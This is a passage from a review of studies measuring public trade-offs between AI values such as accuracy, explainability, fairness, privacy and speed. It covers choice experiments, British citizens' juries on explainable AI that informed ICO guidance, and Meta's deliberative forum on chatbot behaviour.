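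In the other trial, *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, An and Zhu (2026) of Peking University and Tsinghua University ask people directly about their values, using AI systems that manage road traffic. Participants first rate the importance of efficiency, safety and the privacy of personal data on a scale from 1 to 9. A control group of 200 then reads a neutral description of such systems. Another 1,800 people choose twice between two systems that differ in how much they improve traffic flow, how safe they are and what data they collect. Everyone then rates the three values again. The trial runs until 31 December 2026.

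Because An and Zhu ask the same question twice and assign people at random, they can measure whether facing a trade-off changes how important people say a value is, which Nussberger and colleagues could not. Unchanged ratings would be weak evidence that the trade-off had no effect, since importance ratings often don't change when they should. Also, one group makes decisions while the other only reads, and choosing could itself sharpen or shift people's views.

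Many of the choices may not involve a trade-off. Three features with two levels each make eight possible systems, and the registration says that the researchers pair them at random. Suppose that most people would consider one level of each feature better, such as collecting less data. Eight systems can be paired in 28 ways, and in 19 of those pairs one system is at least as good as the other on all three features, so a person can choose it without giving anything up. If An and Zhu use all the pairs, nearly half of the 1,800 participants would face no trade-off in either of their two choices.

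This would weaken the comparison with the control group, but it could also solve the problem of choosing versus reading. People see randomly chosen pairs, so those who get only easy pairs could serve as a second control group. They would make the same number of choices about the same kind of system without giving anything up.

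## Choice experiments that measure how much people give up

Unlike the slider studies, choice experiments can state how much of one value people would lose, so they can yield an exchange rate.

### How the method works

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) used this method to study automated hiring in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They described each hiring system by six features: who decides, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, and whether applicants get an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start and an independent check for bias. A computer randomly picked a level for each feature, such as 10%, 20% or 30% wrongful rejections, and showed two systems side by side in a table. Each job seeker saw eight pairs and chose the system she would rather be judged by in each. In total, 1,919 Americans made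 about 15,000 choices.

The systems in a pair usually differ in several ways, so we learn little from a single choice. But because each system's features are set at random, the systems that give explanations have about the same error rates, on average, as those that don't. If people still choose the systems that give explanations more often, the explanations must be the reason.

To get an exchange rate, researchers usually assume that people choose the system with the higher utility, meaning how much they like it overall. With two features, the utility of a system is:

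U = b₁ × explanation + b₂ × accuracy + e

Here "explanation" is 1 if the system explains its decisions and 0 if it doesn't, and accuracy is in percentage points. The term e covers everything else that sways a choice, including whim and inattention. Under a standard assumption about how e varies, the chance that someone chooses system A over system B follows the logit formula:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

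V is the utility without e. A computer then finds the values of b₁ and b₂ that best fit the choices people made.

Suppose the estimates are b₁ = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.08. An explanation then adds as much utility as 0.4 / 0.08 = 5 points of accuracy, which is the exchange rate. If the explaining system is 10 points less accurate than the other, its relative utility is 0.4 − (0.08 × 10) = −0.4, and the formula gives it a 40% chance of being chosen.

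| Accuracy given up | Difference in utility | Share choosing the explaining system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | +0.16 | 54% |
| 5 points | 0 | 50% |
| 10 points | −0.40 | 40% |
| 20 points | −1.20 | 23% |

A developer who heard only that "people will give up 5 points" would not know that 40% of choices still favor the explanation when it means giving up 10 points. The simple formula does not show whether four in ten people would always choose the explanation or everyone would choose it four times in ten.

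Many studies report a simpler figure, the average marginal component effect. This is the average change in the chance that people choose a system when one level of a feature replaces another. In the hiring study, an explanation raised that chance by 12.8 percentage points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points. Wang and colleagues warn against reading exchange rates from such comparisons, so these figures don't show that an explanation is worth about 9 points of wrongful rejections. The average mixes how many people want a feature with how strongly they want it. If an explanation makes three people in ten 50 points more likely to choose a system and the other seven 10 points less likely, the average effect is +8 points, although most people would rather not have it.

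### Accuracy against equal outcomes

An algorithm that ignores race and sex can still make more mistakes about one group than another, and correcting this may reduce its overall accuracy. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 American adults to choose between two algorithms for lending, insurance or health care. The "equal treatment" algorithm ignored group membership and was more accurate, while the "equal impact" algorithm was less accurate but designed to produce similar results across groups. Each person made 12 choices, and the loss of accuracy and the disadvantage to the worse-off group varied at random.

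Support for equal impact grew with the harm it would prevent. When the equal treatment algorithm was 5% more likely to misclassify people in the disadvantaged group, 47% chose equal impact. When it was 20% more likely, 61% chose equal impact.

Mourali and colleagues doubted that everyone had understood these percentages, so they used counts instead in a follow-up with 594 people about bank loans. In one version, participants read that the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women.

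| Accuracy given up | Chose equal impact, first experiment | Chose equal impact, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Not asked | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | Not asked | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | Excluded |

The researchers excluded the last follow-up result because a typing error showed some participants a wrongful refusal rate of 917%. The other follow-up figures are predictions for a typical participant. Participants differed so much that the actual shares were probably closer to half than predicted.

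Support dropped below half at a loss of roughly 13 points in the first experiment and roughly 8 in the follow-up, for which the same researchers changed the presentation. The counts may have made the errors more vivid. The follow-up also included a 2-point loss, which could have made 10 points look large.

In the follow-up, the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 qualified men and 15 of every 100 qualified women. If equal numbers of qualified men and women apply, the total wrongly refused is the same as with rates of 5 and 25 per 100. The lost accuracy must then come from loans to people who would not repay them, which is mainly the bank's problem. Participants may not have worked this out, because the survey described the loss as a fall in overall accuracy.

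Political party made a large difference. In the first experiment, the estimated chance of choosing equal impact was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. A loss of accuracy reduced support by a similar amount in all three groups, so the parties differed mainly in how much they favored equal impact to begin with. At a 5-point loss, Republicans were about evenly split, and at a 20-point loss even Democrats preferred the more accurate algorithm. A survey that mentioned only the 20-point loss would therefore have found that both parties preferred the more accurate algorithm.

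Equality mattered less to people in a larger study. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed 9,030 American adults about either loans or whether to jail defendants before trial. Each person chose ten times between two decision-makers, which could be humans or algorithms. A table showed the crime or default rate under each one, and the percentages of low-risk white and low-risk minority people it wrongly jailed or refused loans. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between those two percentages.

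In the jail scenario, respondents cared much more about reducing wrongful jailing than about whether the rates for white and minority defendants matched. They valued closing a 20-point gap between the two rates about as much as cutting both rates by 3 points. They still gave more weight to wrongful jailing of minority defendants than of white ones. If the minority rate was the higher of the two and fell by 10 points, the coefficients imply that the decision-maker's chance of being chosen would rise by about 10 points, and only 2 of those would come from the narrower gap.

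The format probably contributed to the difference between the two studies. Mourali and colleagues stated the disadvantage on its own row of the table, while Bansak and Paulson left respondents to subtract one rate from the other. However, people who took longer over the survey or had a degree gave the gap no more weight than others did, so the arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

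People also slightly preferred humans. When a human and an algorithm performed equally well on average, people chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often in the jail scenario and 4.3 points more often for loans. In the jail scenario, an algorithm could offset this disadvantage with a crime rate 8 points lower. Respondents judged humans and algorithms by nearly the same priorities, which suggests that people don't hold machines to a special standard of fairness.

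### Speed against wrongful rejections

Governments use AI to process welfare claims faster, but some systems have wrongly rejected people or accused them of fraud. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested how many extra rejections people would accept for a quicker decision, and whether claimants agreed with everyone else.

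In the first of three studies, 987 Americans considered an AI system that would cut the usual eight-week wait by one to six weeks but make 5% to 30% more false rejections than public servants. They rated 36 combinations from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Among those who answered for themselves, one week saved made up for 2.4 percentage points of extra false rejections. In a British study with a four-week wait, the figure was 5 points.

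The British participants were not necessarily more tolerant of errors, because a week was a quarter of their wait but only an eighth of the American one. Both results come to about 0.2 points for each 1% of the wait saved. The third study, a choice experiment with 800 Americans that stated the time saved as a percentage, also found about 0.2. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the studies differed in format and in the benefit involved. Even so, an agency should not apply a figure such as "5 points per week" from one benefit to another with a longer wait.

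The wording also leaves the size of the harm unclear. If public servants wrongly reject 30% of eligible claims, as the third study told participants to assume, a "10% higher chance" of false rejection could mean 40% or 33%. Dong and colleagues treat the increases as percentage points, but some participants may have assumed a much smaller increase.

Claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide, by about 6 points on the 100-point scale in both of the first two studies. When choosing between two AI systems, claimants gave errors about 9% less weight than non-claimants did and speed about half as much weight, so they accepted fewer extra errors for the same gain in speed. The lower weight on errors does not support the obvious explanation for their reluctance, that they fear wrongful rejection more. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about something else that outsiders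 fail to recognise.

The researchers also asked some claimants and non-claimants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one, even though the researchers paid British participants for accurate guesses. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost correctly. This is a problem for any consultation that reports a national average. Only about a fifth of the American sample were claimants, and asking the rest to consider claimants' views would not have corrected the result.

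### Why explanations win in one study and lose in another

Americans in the slider studies leaned towards accuracy over explainability, whereas Danes seemed to prefer explainability. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) had 1,027 Danish adults choose 12 times between three AI systems for hospitals, with "None of these" as a fourth option. The researchers then expressed the relative weight of six features as percentages adding up to 100%.

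| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the physician or the system is responsible | 46.8% |
| How well anyone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether developers have tested for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well the system performs | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| How severe the disease is | 1.5% |

Suppose one system performs as well as a physician and explains its decisions equally well, while another performs significantly better but explains nothing. If they are otherwise identical, applying the logit formula to the study's average coefficients gives the first system about an 80% chance of being chosen.

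The conflict with the slider studies is smaller than it appears, because the slider studies let accuracy vary over a much wider range. The worst system in the Danish study was "equally good" as a physician, so nobody risked a worse diagnosis than a physician's by asking for an explanation. The American slider ran down to "not at all accurate". Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including systems worse than physicians would probably have changed how much weight performance carried. They left such systems out because they expected hospitals to refuse them.

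The labels may also have had an effect. A patient who reads "significantly better" does not learn how many wrong diagnoses the system would prevent. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) suggests that such general descriptions might have understated the importance of accuracy, in a plan for a later study titled *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children’s Social Care*.

People's choices also depend on the setting. Danish participants compared the AI with a physician, who could be expected to give reasons and whom 89% of them trusted at least to some degree. People applying for a permit have no such relationship with the office. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes an experiment in which 2,143 people in the UK chose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. Cost and accuracy mattered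 more to them than human involvement, and for parking permits they preferred to limit human discretion.

The Danish result therefore suggests that once a system is at least as good as a doctor, Danes would rather have an explanation than a further improvement. It does not show that they would accept a less accurate diagnosis to get an explanation.

Wang and colleagues found that job seekers valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. Explanations showed the same pattern. If job seekers wanted explanations and appeals only to catch mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. They apparently want some way to challenge or understand a decision even when the system makes fewer errors. However, the survey did not say how often appeals succeed, so some respondents may have doubted that an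 appeal would fix anything.

Job seekers were also 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it allowed an appeal. In the British welfare study, telling people that rejected claimants could appeal to a public servant had no detectable effect on their answers. The job seekers compared systems with and without an appeal side by side (joint evaluation), while each welfare participant saw only one arrangement (separate evaluation). That could explain the different results, but the two studies also concerned different decisions.

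### The people behind an average

In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) showed 1,099 Germans eight cards, each describing an AI system for detecting tax fraud. A green tick or red cross showed whether the system met each of seven principles, and people rated every card from 1 to 7. On average, a tick for accountability raised the rating by 0.80 points, and ticks for fairness, security, privacy and accuracy each raised it by about 0.65. Explainability added 0.57, and the seventh principle, leaving humans out of the decision, added 0.32, perhaps because people thought a machine would be less biased. Averages like these can make the public look moderate even when few people are.

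The researchers concluded that Germans consider the principles about equally important. They then sorted respondents by their answers and found five groups:

- 31% wanted every principle met
- 24% hardly responded to any of them
- 15% cared most about privacy, security and accountability
- 15% cared most about fairness, accuracy and accountability
- 14% mainly wanted a human in control

The largest group gave one card an average of 6.34 and none of the other seven more than 2.28. The favourite apparently met all or nearly all of the principles. These people rejected any system with several crosses, much like people who refuse to trade a sacred value, and do not seem to have weighed one principle against another. Adding up a separate value for each tick spreads the one large jump in their scores evenly over the principles, which makes an all-or-nothing demand look like balanced priorities.

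The ticks and crosses also had no amounts attached. A tick for accuracy meant "virtually no errors", but a cross could mean a few mistakes or a great many. Because people rated each card separately, they could give every card a low rating instead of deciding which flaw they would rather accept. The study therefore doesn't measure how much of one quality people would give up to get more of another.

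*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* found a similar result when it sorted participants into groups. Privacy, fairness and transparency ranked highest overall, but the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference except for responsibility. The paper calls them "ethically disengaged". Some of them may have found eleven principles too many to compare and chosen almost at random, which would look the same in the data as not caring.

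Economists model this variety with a mixed logit, which lets the coefficients differ from person to person and uses each person's repeated choices to estimate how widely they vary. Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans to apply it to software that helps British social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. Participants read that out of every 100 referred children, social workers without the software miss 10 who are at risk and needlessly investigate 10 who are safe. They then choose between programs that prevent some of each kind of mistake and vary in how open they are about how they work.

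This design would show separately how much people would give up to avoid each of the two mistakes. A person might give up a clear explanation if doing so saved two children in a hundred from abuse, but not if it spared two families an investigation. The registration, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025), lists a planned sample of 2,211 participants in July and August 2025. No results seem to have been published yet.

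### What the exchange rates depend on

Bansak and Paulson's two scenarios show how strongly the levels shown to respondents can affect the figures. Each rate ranged from 10% to 50% in the jail scenario but only from 0% to 10% in the loan scenario, a range a quarter as wide. The table below shows how many percentage points a decision-maker's chance of being chosen falls when each measure gets worse.

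| Measure | Jail, per point | Jail, full range | Loans, per point | Loans, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 | 44 | 4.3 | 43 |
| Wrongful decisions, white people | 0.6 | 24 | 2.6 | 26 |
| Wrongful decisions, minority people | 0.8 | 32 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |

Respondents probably judged each number by its place between the best and worst they had seen, since the effect of the full range is almost the same in both scenarios. The less likely explanation is that a rise in unpaid loans bothers people four times as much as an equal rise in crime. Exchange rates within one scenario are more reliable because all the outcomes there varied over the same range, but a study that gave crime a wide range and wrongful jailing a narrow one could have produced a very different ratio.

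The choices are also hypothetical, since participants didn't have to live with the system they picked. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that people tend to overstate what they would pay in such surveys, although one study of immigration found that survey choices resembled real decisions. Inattention is another problem, since earlier research found that only about 80% of participants in choice experiments choose consistently. To check for this, Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans to repeat the first pair with the two programs swapped and see who gives the same answer.

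None of the losses came from measurements of the systems described. Mourali and colleagues' own worked example shows how much this could matter. Equalising a bank's treatment of qualified applicants reduced accuracy by 15 points when the bank lowered its threshold for everyone, but by only 5 when it lowered the threshold for the disadvantaged group alone. Going by the first experiment's figures, most people would accept the 5-point loss and might well reject the 15-point one. However, the method with the smaller loss treats applicants differently by group, which may be illegal and which many people would object to in itself.

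In several of these experiments, participants did not learn that one value comes at the expense of another. Wang and colleagues set every feature independently, so a hiring system that offered an explanation was equally likely to be more or less accurate than its rival. The method can still estimate how much of one feature people would give up for another, because enough pairs happen to involve a conflict. But a job seeker could finish all eight choices with no reason to think that explanations reduce accuracy. Mourali and colleagues did state the conflict, always describing the equal impact algorithm as the less accurate one.

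None of these experiments included a group that answered without seeing the amounts. Bansak and Paulson came closest by asking respondents to rank three goals after making their ten choices. In the jail scenario, 26% ranked equal rates of wrongful decisions first and 20% ranked low rates first. In the loan scenario, the figures were 24% and 18%. In their earlier choices, respondents had put low rates ahead of equal rates. The researchers suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may have given the answer they thought was expected. But everyone ranked the goals after seeing the same kinds of figures, so the mismatch cannot show that the figures changed anyone's mind. Testing that would require a random half of the respondents to rank the goals before making any choices.

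## Citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

In February and March 2019, 36 people in Coventry and Manchester served on the citizens' juries that the ICO helped commission. Each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the systems somewhat less accurate. Unlike participants in the slider studies, they both rated how important an explanation was and chose between systems that did and did not give one.

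The ICO and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned the juries. The ICO wanted the results for guidance it had to write. In 2018, the British government had asked it and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to help organisations explain AI decisions to the people affected. The Manchester centre was studying public views of AI in healthcare. Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a social enterprise, ran the juries with the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the method in the 1970s.

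### The jurors and their witnesses

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that 451 people applied, mostly through a job website. The organisers chose 18 for each jury to roughly match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match jurors' views on automation to those in a national survey. Among both jurors and survey respondents, 64% were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. Each juror received £500 plus expenses.

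The Jefferson Center describes the recruitment as "random selection", but people had to apply. The organisers could balance the juries on the traits they measured, but not on curiosity about AI or having a week to spare.

According to the ICO, jurors heard from four experts on the first two days. Professor Olhede explained the trade-off and Rhiannon Webster covered the law. Dr Freitas then argued for prioritising accuracy, and Professor Winfield for prioritising explanations. Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias towards either side.

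Jurors spent the next two days on four scenarios. For each, they watched an interview with someone who knew the field and heard from Allan Tucker, a computer scientist, about what the systems could explain. They discussed the systems in small groups, then voted anonymously and listed up to three reasons.

| System | Accuracy | Compared with a human expert | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: expert system, which follows written rules | 75% | Worse | Full: people can trace the reasoning from start to end |
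| B: random forest, which combines many decision trees | 85% | About equal | Partial: people can learn which factors mattered, but not how |
| C: deep learning, which uses large neural networks | 95% | Better | None |

### How they voted

The first column of numbers below shows how many jurors said it was very or fairly important for the person affected to receive an explanation. The other three show which system jurors thought the organisation should choose.

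| Scenario | Explanation important | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 10 | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 13 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 24 | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 26 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Because each system had a stated accuracy percentage, the votes put rough limits on how much accuracy jurors would give up. In the criminal justice scenario, 28 of the 36 gave up at least 10 points to get some explanation, and 15 of them gave up 20. In the stroke scenario, 31 would not give up even 10. The woman in the earlier example, who would give up at most 5 points, would have chosen system C all four times, however important she considered explanations.

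The kidney votes show that a person can value an explanation and still give it up. Thirteen jurors called an explanation important, but only three jurors chose a system that provided one, so at least ten of the 13 must have chosen system C, which provided none. Their choices were consistent with their answers, since 12 of the 13 had called it "fairly" rather than "very" important.

Most jurors did not consider explanations important in either healthcare scenario, perhaps because they had spent two days hearing that explanations might reduce accuracy. By contrast, van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI. The survey did not ask them to give up accuracy, which may account for part of the difference. Doctors also have their own reason to want explanations, since they may have to answer for the decision.

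The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where Manchester's jurors split equally among the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B. Both juries had the same witnesses, materials and facilitators. The difference could be partly chance, but jurors who talk for days also influence one another. Their 36 votes are therefore weaker evidence about the public than the votes of 36 people who had never met.

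### The reasons they gave

In the healthcare scenarios, jurors mostly argued that accuracy saves lives, since a bad match could waste a kidney that would have helped someone else. They also expected accurate systems to free doctors for other work and save the health service money. Explanations seemed less useful to them. One Coventry group said of a kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors also reasoned that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached a diagnosis, and that patients cannot change the biological facts behind it.

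A few jurors disagreed. Some thought an explanation could help a patient avoid a second stroke. One worried that doctors would follow a machine that was almost always right even when it was wrong, especially if it gave no reasons. Another pointed out that the kidney system's data would favour people who were already fairly healthy.

Outside healthcare, jurors thought people could act on an explanation. A rejected applicant could improve before applying again, and an offender could learn what to work on in rehabilitation. Either could challenge a decision based on a mistake. Jurors also wanted explanations so that someone could find and correct bias, which they considered more likely when a system learns from records of human judgments. Some instead favoured system C because it would remove the prejudices of individual police officers, and others because better predictions might mean fewer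 repeat offences.

Some of these reasons make it harder to treat the votes as a measure of how much accuracy jurors would give up for an explanation. In the recruitment scenario, jurors doubted that there was a single best candidate, so it was unclear what a 95% accurate shortlist would get right. One juror did not believe that AI could detect something "as abstract as potential to reoffend". A juror who thinks the 95% figure is meaningless does not see choosing the 75% system as giving up accuracy. Others liked system A because they expected officers to talk to the offender and take remorse into account, which is a preference for human contact as much as for explanations.

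### Whether anyone changed their mind

The organisers recorded jurors' views beforehand only through the screening question about automation, and van der Veer and colleagues do not report asking it again. Even asking it again would have measured comfort with automation rather than how much people value explanations.

Comparing the screening answers with the votes can give the false impression that jurors changed their minds about automation. Twenty-three jurors had been uncomfortable with more automation, and at least 20 of them chose system C for kidneys. But all three options were automated, so nobody could vote to leave the decision to a doctor. A juror could dislike automation as much as before and still prefer the most accurate system.

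Other evidence of change is anecdotal. According to HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from a health research centre in Manchester, jurors at first worried about lost jobs, hacking and robots taking over, but later recognised benefits such as fewer human errors. One Coventry juror told the Jefferson Center that AI had been "absolutely unfamiliar and daunting" and that they now felt "like quite an expert". Jurors evidently felt they had learned something, but many may have had no opinion about explanations beforehand.

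In January 2016, two earlier Manchester juries of 17 people each spent three days considering how far patients should control access to their records, and the organisers did record each juror's views at the start and finish (HeRC, 2016). Polling the 2019 jurors the same way would have shown how many changed their views and in which direction, but not whether the accuracy figures were the reason, because the jurors also heard advocates, learned about the law and listened to each other.

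### Disputes about the result

The juries' official report found clear preferences for accuracy in some settings. McGrath (2021) reanalysed the findings in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the information systems conference ICIS. McGrath interprets them in terms of ambivalence instead, adds further metrics, and argues that the findings could have been different if jurors had considered other forms of explanation.

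The votes partly support the argument about ambivalence, since at least ten jurors valued an explanation for a kidney match but did not choose one. The argument does not overturn the result, however, because people who are torn may still prefer one system, and a hospital that can buy only one needs to know which.

The argument about forms of explanation is stronger. Jurors could choose only how much of a system's reasoning people would learn. The ICO acknowledges that someone who gives up learning the reasoning may still want other information, such as how the developer checked that the system was safe. Some jurors also thought that explanations could come after treatment, or mattered only if something went wrong and there was an inquiry. None of the three systems offered either arrangement.

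As the ICO acknowledges, jurors heard little about robustness, meaning how well a system performs when conditions change, and this may have led them to trust the accuracy figures too much. A single percentage also counts all errors equally, even though missing a stroke can be fatal and a false alarm may only lead to another scan.

The ICO also suspects that its questions encouraged jurors to imagine being among the majority who get a correct decision. When it discussed the results with industry representatives in March 2019, some doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving the wrong diagnosis. System C would misdiagnose 5 people in 100 without explaining why, while system A would misdiagnose 25 but let them examine its reasoning.

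Jurors had to treat the systems as finished products, so they could not choose to spend more time or money making system C explainable. They also could not choose a simple model that was just as accurate, although INSEAD's *Does making AI more accurate make it harder to understand?* reports that explainable models lost no accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest running a simple model beside a complex one and showing both results, which would have been a useful fourth option.

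Some of the industry representatives thought the real obstacle to explanations was cost and staff time, not technology. If they were right, the juries should have weighed explanations against money and staff time rather than accuracy. Someone who would not accept ten more wrong diagnoses in a hundred to get an explanation might accept a slightly more expensive health service.

Even the contrast between healthcare and the other fields is uncertain, because the witnesses differed. For the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supports people after strokes. For the others, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Van der Veer and colleagues list this as a limitation. The patient's situation may have made accuracy feel urgent, though hearing from rejected applicants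 would probably have further strengthened the case for explanations. The order of the scenarios is less likely to explain the contrast, since the healthcare ones came first and third.

### What the ICO did with the result

Jurors also answered general questions on the fifth day. None thought that every AI decision needed an explanation, and only one wanted explanations where a human would not normally give any. Most jurors wanted AI decisions to come with an explanation similar to a human's where a human would normally give one. The ICO cited this finding when it published its draft guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, in December 2019. The draft says that people should expect an explanation from those responsible for an AI system wherever they would expect one from a human.

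However, the ICO did not exempt healthcare. Van der Veer and colleagues had concluded that a right to an explanation in all circumstances might go against people's wishes and interests. But the jurors' votes on what organisations should do could not change the law, and the draft states that data protection law "still expects" organisations to explain any AI-assisted decision that involves personal data.

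The ICO instead used the research to advise organisations on which explanation to give. Its guidance section *What are the contextual factors?* lists five considerations, drawn mainly from research with the public: the field, the impact on the person, the type of data, the urgency and the audience. A patient with an urgent diagnosis may mainly want to know what happens next and whether the system is safe. If a decision relies on social data, such as records of someone's behaviour, the person may care more about which data the system used and how the organisation prevented discrimination. This approach fits the jurors' reasons better than a simple choice between explaining and not explaining.

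The guidance allows systems like C under certain conditions. According to its checklist in *Task 3*, organisations that use such a system should establish that it suits the purpose and that they have the capacity to run it responsibly. They should also identify additional tools that could help explain it.

European guidelines give similar advice. PANELFIT's *Opting for the technical solution* suggests that accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explanations more in policing, while people value both similarly in recruitment. The juries would be weak evidence for such a rule, especially in recruitment, where they disagreed with each other.

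The ICO's guidance was never legally binding, but the regulator is now preparing a formal code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). If the ICO draws on the 2019 juries for the code, it will be relying on views formed before people had used chatbots that can fluently explain almost anything, whether or not the explanation reflects how they reached their answer.

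### Juries that ask for conditions

No well-documented jury from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked participants to weigh stated amounts of one AI value against another. *A Step Too Far?* describes the two Australian juries that came closest in method, held in 2025 with 12 people in Melbourne and 11 in the farming region around Mildura. The jurors read a factual briefing, heard from five expert witnesses and considered under what conditions, if any, they would accept fully automated farms.

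An Australian jury on healthcare had a similar task in 2023. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* quotes its question, which asked under what circumstances, "if any", health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. This wording let jurors reject AI altogether, which the British juries could not do. It also let them ask for accuracy, explanations and human oversight all at once, without deciding which they would give up first.

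## Deliberative polls on chatbots and AI agents

Unlike the ICO's juries, deliberative polls survey people before and after the briefing and discussion. They also involve hundreds of people, and organisers usually give both surveys to a control group that skips the briefing and discussion. Meta, which owns Facebook and makes chatbots, has held several deliberative polls on AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's director, James Fishkin, developed the method.

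### Meta's forum on how chatbots should behave

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US spent a weekend considering 38 proposals for how chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*:

1. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 4,000 people in each country, and about a third of them said they were interested in taking part.
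2. The organisers invited most of the interested people and kept the rest as controls.
3. Participants received background material and a list of pros and cons for the proposals, which an advisory committee had vetted.
4. They met by video in small groups. Software managed the queue to speak, nudged quiet people and helped each group agree on questions for panels of competing experts.
5. Participants took the survey again, as did 1,108 controls who had seen none of the material.

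People rated most of the proposals separately, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). They learned about the proposals' possible downsides, but the proposals included no amounts, and nobody had to give up one proposal to get another. In Brazil, 83% supported letting chatbots personalise conversations using someone's online activity if that person agrees, and 61% wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised responses that use no such data, so at least 44% must have supported both.

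To separate the effect of the forum from anything else that happened that autumn, Chang and colleagues subtracted the controls' change from the participants':

net change = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal would let chatbots use a person's emotional cues to guide the conversation, as long as the person knows. In Germany, participants' average support rose from 7.02 to 7.42 while the control group's fell from 6.82 to 6.60, a net change of 0.62 points. In Brazil, participants' support rose by 0.48 points, more than in Germany, but the control group's rose by 0.49, so the forum apparently had no effect there.

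The table shows the net changes on the proposals closest to value preferences. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be as human-like as possible, if the user is informed | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Be as human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Use emotional cues, if the user is informed | −0.01 | +0.62* | +0.61* | +0.15 |
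| Be predictable rather than edgy, if the chatbot is mainly for information | +0.12 | +0.71* | +0.11 | +0.15 |
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations, if the user is informed and can see and delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Cite only peer-reviewed science or major press outlets | +0.29 | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.55* |
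| Rely mainly on the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |

The most consistent change concerned privacy. In Brazil, Spain and the US, participants became more opposed to chatbots using past conversations without telling users, and more supportive of the same feature when users know about it and can delete the record. Among American participants, opposition to the undisclosed version rose from 36% before the forum to 52% afterwards.

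Views on human-likeness moved in opposite directions in Spain and Germany. When the survey simply asked whether chatbots should be human-like, the share of Spanish participants in favour rose from 38% to 54%, while the German average fell from 5.20 to 4.77. Chang and colleagues give no net figure for this question. People in both countries discussed the same proposals, so a briefing that favoured one side would not easily explain the opposite movements.

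### How far to trust the changes

The net figures cover 36 proposals in four countries, or 144 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. So the forum changed opinions, but any single figure might be due to chance. The US had only four significant changes.

The largest German figure may also be partly due to the two groups drifting towards each other. Participants' support for relying on national organisations started at 5.32 and rose by about half a point, while the controls' started at 6.02 and fell by about half a point, although nobody had briefed them. In Germany, the groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began. Only 39% of the people invited attended the weekend, whereas 74% of the controls completed the second survey, so the participants were probably more interested in AI or had more free time.

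Several opinions did not change significantly in any country once the controls' answers were taken into account:

- whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise conversations, with or without permission
- whether they should be predictable and inoffensive by default
- whether users should control how predictable a chatbot is
- whether chatbots should rely mainly on globally recognised sources, such as the World Health Organization
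- whether they should use conversational tactics to draw out a user's deepest feelings

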